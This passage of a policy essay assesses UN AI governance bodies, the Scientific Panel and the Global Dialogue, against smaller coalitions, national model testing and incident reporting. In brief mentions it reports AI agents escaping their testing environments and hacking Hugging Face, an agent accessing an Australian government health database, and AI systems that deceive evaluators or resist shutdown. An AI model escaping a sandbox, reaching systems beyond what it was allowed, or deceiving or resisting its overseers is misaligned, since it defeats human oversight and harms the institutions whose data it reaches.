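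The Panel's membership looks less diverse when one considers careers. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* finds that most members studied in North America and Europe and have worked mainly in the Global North. That weakens the Panel's claim to represent places where AI is a foreign product. It matters less for the quality of the science, since leading AI research is heavily concentrated in a few countries, and someone who trained abroad may still know conditions at home well. The Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative (2025), in a white paper on the Panel's design, treated scientific rigour and legitimacy as goals to balance. Choosing more members who built their careers in the South would improve legitimacy and need not reduce rigour much, but it would require a deliberate search.

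The Panel's preliminary report covers both sets of concerns, including neglected languages and unequal computing power as well as AI systems that deceive their evaluators or resist shutdown. The members had about three months after their first meeting to write it, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The independence of the Panel's members is a separate question. They have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and UN rules on the conduct of experts apply to them. Some have also worked in the industry they are assessing. Silvio Savarese, for example, has been chief scientist at Salesforce, and Joëlle Barral a research director at Google DeepMind. Excluding them would deprive the Panel of knowledge that few outsiders have. But a promise to refuse instructions does little to address the bias of a member who sincerely shares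 an employer's view of the field, and the report lists members by country without naming their employers. Adding those affiliations to the list would be an easy improvement.

The money comes from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor, none of which is in the Global South. The staff who help with drafting are accountable to the Panel on substance, which gives its members some protection from the UN officials who run the secretariat.

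Seifert and many others signed a paper on AI's risks. In its introduction to that paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that AI's impacts are harder to measure than those of climate change and "more deeply entangled in geopolitical tensions". Governments may distrust a panel's findings even when the panel meets high standards of independence.

### Authoritarian governments

A universal forum also gives seats to governments that use AI to monitor and censor their citizens. These governments could weaken language on human rights or present control of information as a safety measure. The Panel includes members from China, Russia and Iran, though a scientist's nationality doesn't reliably indicate their loyalties. Hoda Heidari, for example, whom the Panel lists under Iran, has taught at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

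Adan replies that keeping the Global South out of Western talks can increase authoritarian influence, because China can then offer an alternative through its Belt and Road infrastructure programme or the BRICS group of emerging economies. The advisory body adds that dialogue between governments that disagree can prepare them to cooperate on safety standards and in a crisis. Such cooperation seems most plausible on loss of control over AI, which no government wants, and least plausible on surveillance.

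The limited powers of the UN's bodies also limit the damage an authoritarian government could do. Neither authoritarian governments nor those that want strict safety rules can use the Dialogue to bind anyone. The objection would be more serious if the UN had more power over AI, and no available source shows how Seifert would answer it.

### Access or risk reduction?

Many governments in the Global South have priorities other than preventing an AI catastrophe. Developing countries worry more about missing out on AI's benefits than about its misuse, according to another article in Tech Policy Press. A forum where they hold most of the seats could spend its time on data centres and training programmes while frontier companies carry on as before.

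The contrast is somewhat too simple, because governments in the Global South also care about risk, though often about different risks. The advisory body's list of topics that major initiatives had neglected includes discrimination and the use of AI in armed conflict, as well as access to computing power. The Compact's first draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, also treats both misuse and missed use as harms.

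As a remedy, the advisory body suggested two meetings a year, one focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. The first two sessions of the Global Dialogue are instead ten months apart, so each has to fit both subjects into two days.

Countries could also accept safety limits in return for access to useful AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly like this, since states that give up nuclear weapons keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. SI's distinction between narrow and advanced AI could support a similar exchange. But companies and a few governments control most of what the Global South would receive, and the Panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models.

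## Should AI safety run through universal forums or smaller coalitions?

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which Seifert and 23 others published with the Carnegie Endowment in August 2024, deals with this choice directly, although it concerns scientific reports rather than rules. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis were the lead authors. It includes a warning that authorship "does not imply agreement with every point", so Seifert's authorship is evidence that he accepted the general plan, but not that he agrees with every part of it.

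### Two reports instead of one

At the time, the British government's report on advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio led, was nearing the end of its one-year mandate, and UN member states were negotiating their own panel. Pouget and colleagues asked who should write such reports in future and concluded that no single body could do it well.

Their main reason is that governments are more likely to act on findings they helped draft, but involving them slows the work. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which helps the findings pass into national policy. But the whole process typically takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Independent scientists can publish every year and attempt forecasts that governments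 would fight over, but governments can more easily ignore their work.

The scope of a report is also a problem. A report that covers only the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, while one that covers everything about AI gives governments more to argue about.

Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed splitting the work. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments closely involved in the drafting. A separate body would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and independent academics would control the text. Governments might endorse that body's list of questions but would have little other role. The UN could formally request the expert report to inform its own, which would give the experts a political audience without making them wait for diplomats.

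The expert report would need a host, and none of the three main candidates did well on every criterion. "Robustness" here means the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
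| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Pouget and colleagues advised against giving both reports to the UN, but said that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

The UN then chose a design close to one that Pouget and colleagues had warned against. They had feared that a scientist-led process at the UN would dilute the content on risk and lose the benefit of involving governments. The Scientific Panel covers a broad range of subjects every year, and its members write in a personal capacity. The Simon Institute (SI) worked to establish the Panel, but no available source shows what Seifert thinks of the final design.

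The Panel has worked faster than the 2024 paper suggested it would. According to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel's first report took about three months, and in September 2026 its members described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The break-in had happened only in July. The British-led report also has a successor, the International AI Safety Report, which Brookings lists beside the Panel's, so there are now two reports. The plan also called for governments to be closely involved in drafting one of them, which has not happened.

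### How the two routes compare

Rules are harder to agree on than evidence because they make somebody give up money or an advantage. Small groups can move faster. The UN took six years to reach its first Dialogue on AI. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents after a three-day summit (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). But in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

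A small group should also be able to agree on stricter terms, because the least willing member limits any group that works by consensus. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the UN's difficulty as moving "beyond the lowest common denominator". But small groups don't always agree on strict terms either. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, found that disagreement over what kinds of rules to develop had restricted even the G7 to high-level measures with limited success.

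Both routes offer contact with AI companies. The G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives in June 2026. In July the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission that includes Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic, but Brookings reports that the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline. Access to unreleased models matters more for safety than access to executives. Several companies have agreed to give an American testing center that access, and the Panel has no comparable role.

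The UN might offer more continuity than the AI summits because a UN mandate does not change with the host. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the summits began with frontier risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 but had turned to investment and adoption by the Paris summit of 2025. The Council expects the 2027 summit in Switzerland to return to safety. But the Global Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, and member states could strengthen or close both of the UN's AI bodies when they review the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028.

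The UN's clearest advantage is how many countries it covers. Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan require developers to test any frontier model for two months before releasing it. One developer expects its next model to earn $1 billion a month, 80% of it from customers in those three countries. It moves to a country outside the agreement.

If the rule applies only to companies based in the three countries, the developer can now release everywhere two months earlier and gain $2 billion. If it applies to every model on sale there, the developer must still wait to serve most of its customers. It then gains only $400 million from early sales elsewhere, which may not cover the cost of moving. A few states with large markets can therefore enforce quite a lot on their own.

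Their rule fails if the developer publishes the model's weights after moving to another country. Anyone could then run the untested model, including people in the three countries, and only the new host government could have prevented the release. A universal forum gives that government a chance to help design the test and accept it. But the forum cannot force the government to accept the test if it would rather have the investment, so the coalition would probably also have to offer something, such as access to chips.

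### The case against the UN route

Roberts and colleagues give the most systematic account of why a strong global body is unlikely. Governments see AI as a source of military and economic advantage, and no authority above them can enforce a deal, so each has reason to doubt that the others will keep it. In 2023, a Chinese delegate told the Security Council's first meeting on AI that American export controls on chips undermined prospects for cooperation. International institutions are also struggling. They have more participants and harder problems than after 1945, and their mandates overlap, which lets companies "forum shop" among standards bodies. Roberts and colleagues add that so few powers can build and regulate AI that a deal between China, the EU and the United States may be enough to reduce the key risks. In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment also cited rivalry between governments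 and noted that private companies hold most AI capabilities.

Roberts and colleagues give a good reply in the same article. They think governments should stop looking for one central institution and improve coordination among existing ones, as they did in climate policy after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009. An expert body would develop common goals, and ideally it would sit at the UN, though they doubt that this is feasible. Citing research on the cybercrime convention, they also note that states with no part in drafting Council of Europe conventions have refused to ratify them and pushed for a UN process instead. This is better evidence that exclusion causes problems than the two failed agreements Adan relies on. Still, their proposal makes the UN one coordinator among several, and somebody else would have to set limits on frontier AI.

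Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, goes further and doubts that governments will make any meaningful preventive agreement, at the UN or in a smaller group. He argues that no large AI power has a reason to offer terms the others could accept. The United States needs little from other countries because it can change how its companies behave through its own laws. Checking compliance would expose secrets that the United States and China both guard, and middle powers have no leverage over either country.

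Timing makes this worse because governments keep revising their view of what AI is, so a compromise may fall apart before anyone signs it. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical regulation and almost failed once AI became politically important. He expects governments to act only after a shock, through narrow deals that leaders negotiate in a hurry. He compares these deals to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came only once Britain could no longer afford the naval race.

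One answer comes from Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. He writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the summaries of the two Dialogues will feed into consultations among governments and then into the review of the Compact, where states could decide to start work on a legal instrument. That gives the talks a purpose, but negotiations would begin in late 2027 at the earliest, so this does little to answer the objection about timing.

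Leicht's recommendations are more useful to the UN's supporters. He wants people to prepare narrow proposals in advance, and to raise awareness of AI in countries that have often brokered agreements, such as Switzerland and Qatar. SI's briefings for diplomats do roughly this, and Seifert said in 2021 that moving quickly requires having designs ready. Someone who accepts nearly all of Leicht's argument can still think that SI should train diplomats, but would find it harder to think that those diplomats should spend the next two years negotiating a general agreement.

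Other critics focus on the UN bodies themselves. Three weeks after the General Assembly created them, Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called them "mostly powerless", citing uncertain funding, US-China rivalry and a lack of enforcement. The secretariat apparently depends on voluntary contributions, possibly including money from technology companies. The mandate also excludes military uses of AI, although the same model can have civilian and military uses. Aneja and Gupta (2026) reached a similar verdict after the first session in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They wrote that researchers and earlier forums had already documented many of the harms under discussion, and that the main challenge now was to act on them.

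Chatham House's own reply is that norms can be powerful without being binding, but the record of non-binding norms on AI is discouraging. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. When Roberts and colleagues wrote in 2024, fewer than a quarter were known to have worked with UNESCO to put it into practice.

Chatham House's other suggestion, that the forum could support smaller side talks, seems more promising because side talks do not need 193 governments to agree. At the first Dialogue, SI co-hosted a side event with a Tsinghua University institute on AI governance, as Wang and Chen (2026) reported in Chinese for Xinhua. The institute's dean, Xue Lan, argued there for open scientific cooperation. One event is little evidence, but it is the kind of contact that SI's founders hoped Geneva would make possible.

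### The first Global Dialogue

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants in Geneva, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. On the co-chairs' count, at least 30 of the 193 UN member states sent no delegation, though all of them could have.

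The United States took part at a low level. Brookings reports that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. This fits American policy during the year. In February, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Washington is more open to smaller groups and supports cooperation among like-minded nations, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

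China took nearly the opposite position. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and asked for a focus on capacity building, according to the Xinhua report *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He also said that countries should be able to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, probably a reference to the United States. But China is also building its own organisation. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. Some participants in a Brookings discussion that month saw it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

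The Dialogue's main product is an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, published on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
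- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these areas concerns dangerous capabilities, loss of control or the testing of frontier models. Safety was on the agenda, and speakers on children's safety wanted independent testing and standards comparable to those for medicine, food and aviation, according to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026). The consultations beforehand help explain the result, because a forum led by governments will reflect their priorities. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

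The next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to produce common understandings on priorities for international AI governance. In October the president of the General Assembly appointed Jihoon Cha and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis to replace López and Tammsaar as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The UN did discuss frontier risk in 2026, but in one of its smallest bodies, the 15-member Security Council. On 23 September the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios warned at the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

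### National and company-led efforts

The NYU Center on International Cooperation reports that by late September 2026, leading researchers and technology executives were warning publicly about increasingly capable AI and disagreeing over whether to slow its development. Such warnings do not commit anyone to action. Participants in the Brookings discussion said they had limited knowledge of how frontier developers reduce risk, beyond published safety frameworks and the documents that accompany new models.

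The G7's Hiroshima AI Process could help. Under it, frontier developers can report on how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. An updated reporting framework came out in May 2026, around a meeting of G7 digital ministers. But the texts that G7 leaders adopted in June did not mention the process, which shows that small coalitions can also neglect their own safety work.

National testing gives governments more access to the companies' models. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under an executive order from June, developers may also give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Brookings notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing and may or may not connect to the center's evaluations.

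Such access matters to the UN as well, because somebody has to find a problem before the Scientific Panel can tell other governments about it. Incident reports are another source of evidence. California's SB 53 has public reporting provisions for four categories of risk, and California and New York have coordinated on how to define an AI incident, according to Brookings. If other places use different definitions, their reports will be hard to compare. Agreeing on a common definition is a modest task that a universal forum could take on without limiting anyone's models.

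None of the five companies with American testing agreements is Chinese, although several firms are turning to Chinese models, according to participants in the Brookings discussion. The agreement between Washington and Beijing partly fills that gap with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the channel for incidents carries warnings only between those two governments, and incidents already affect other countries. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.
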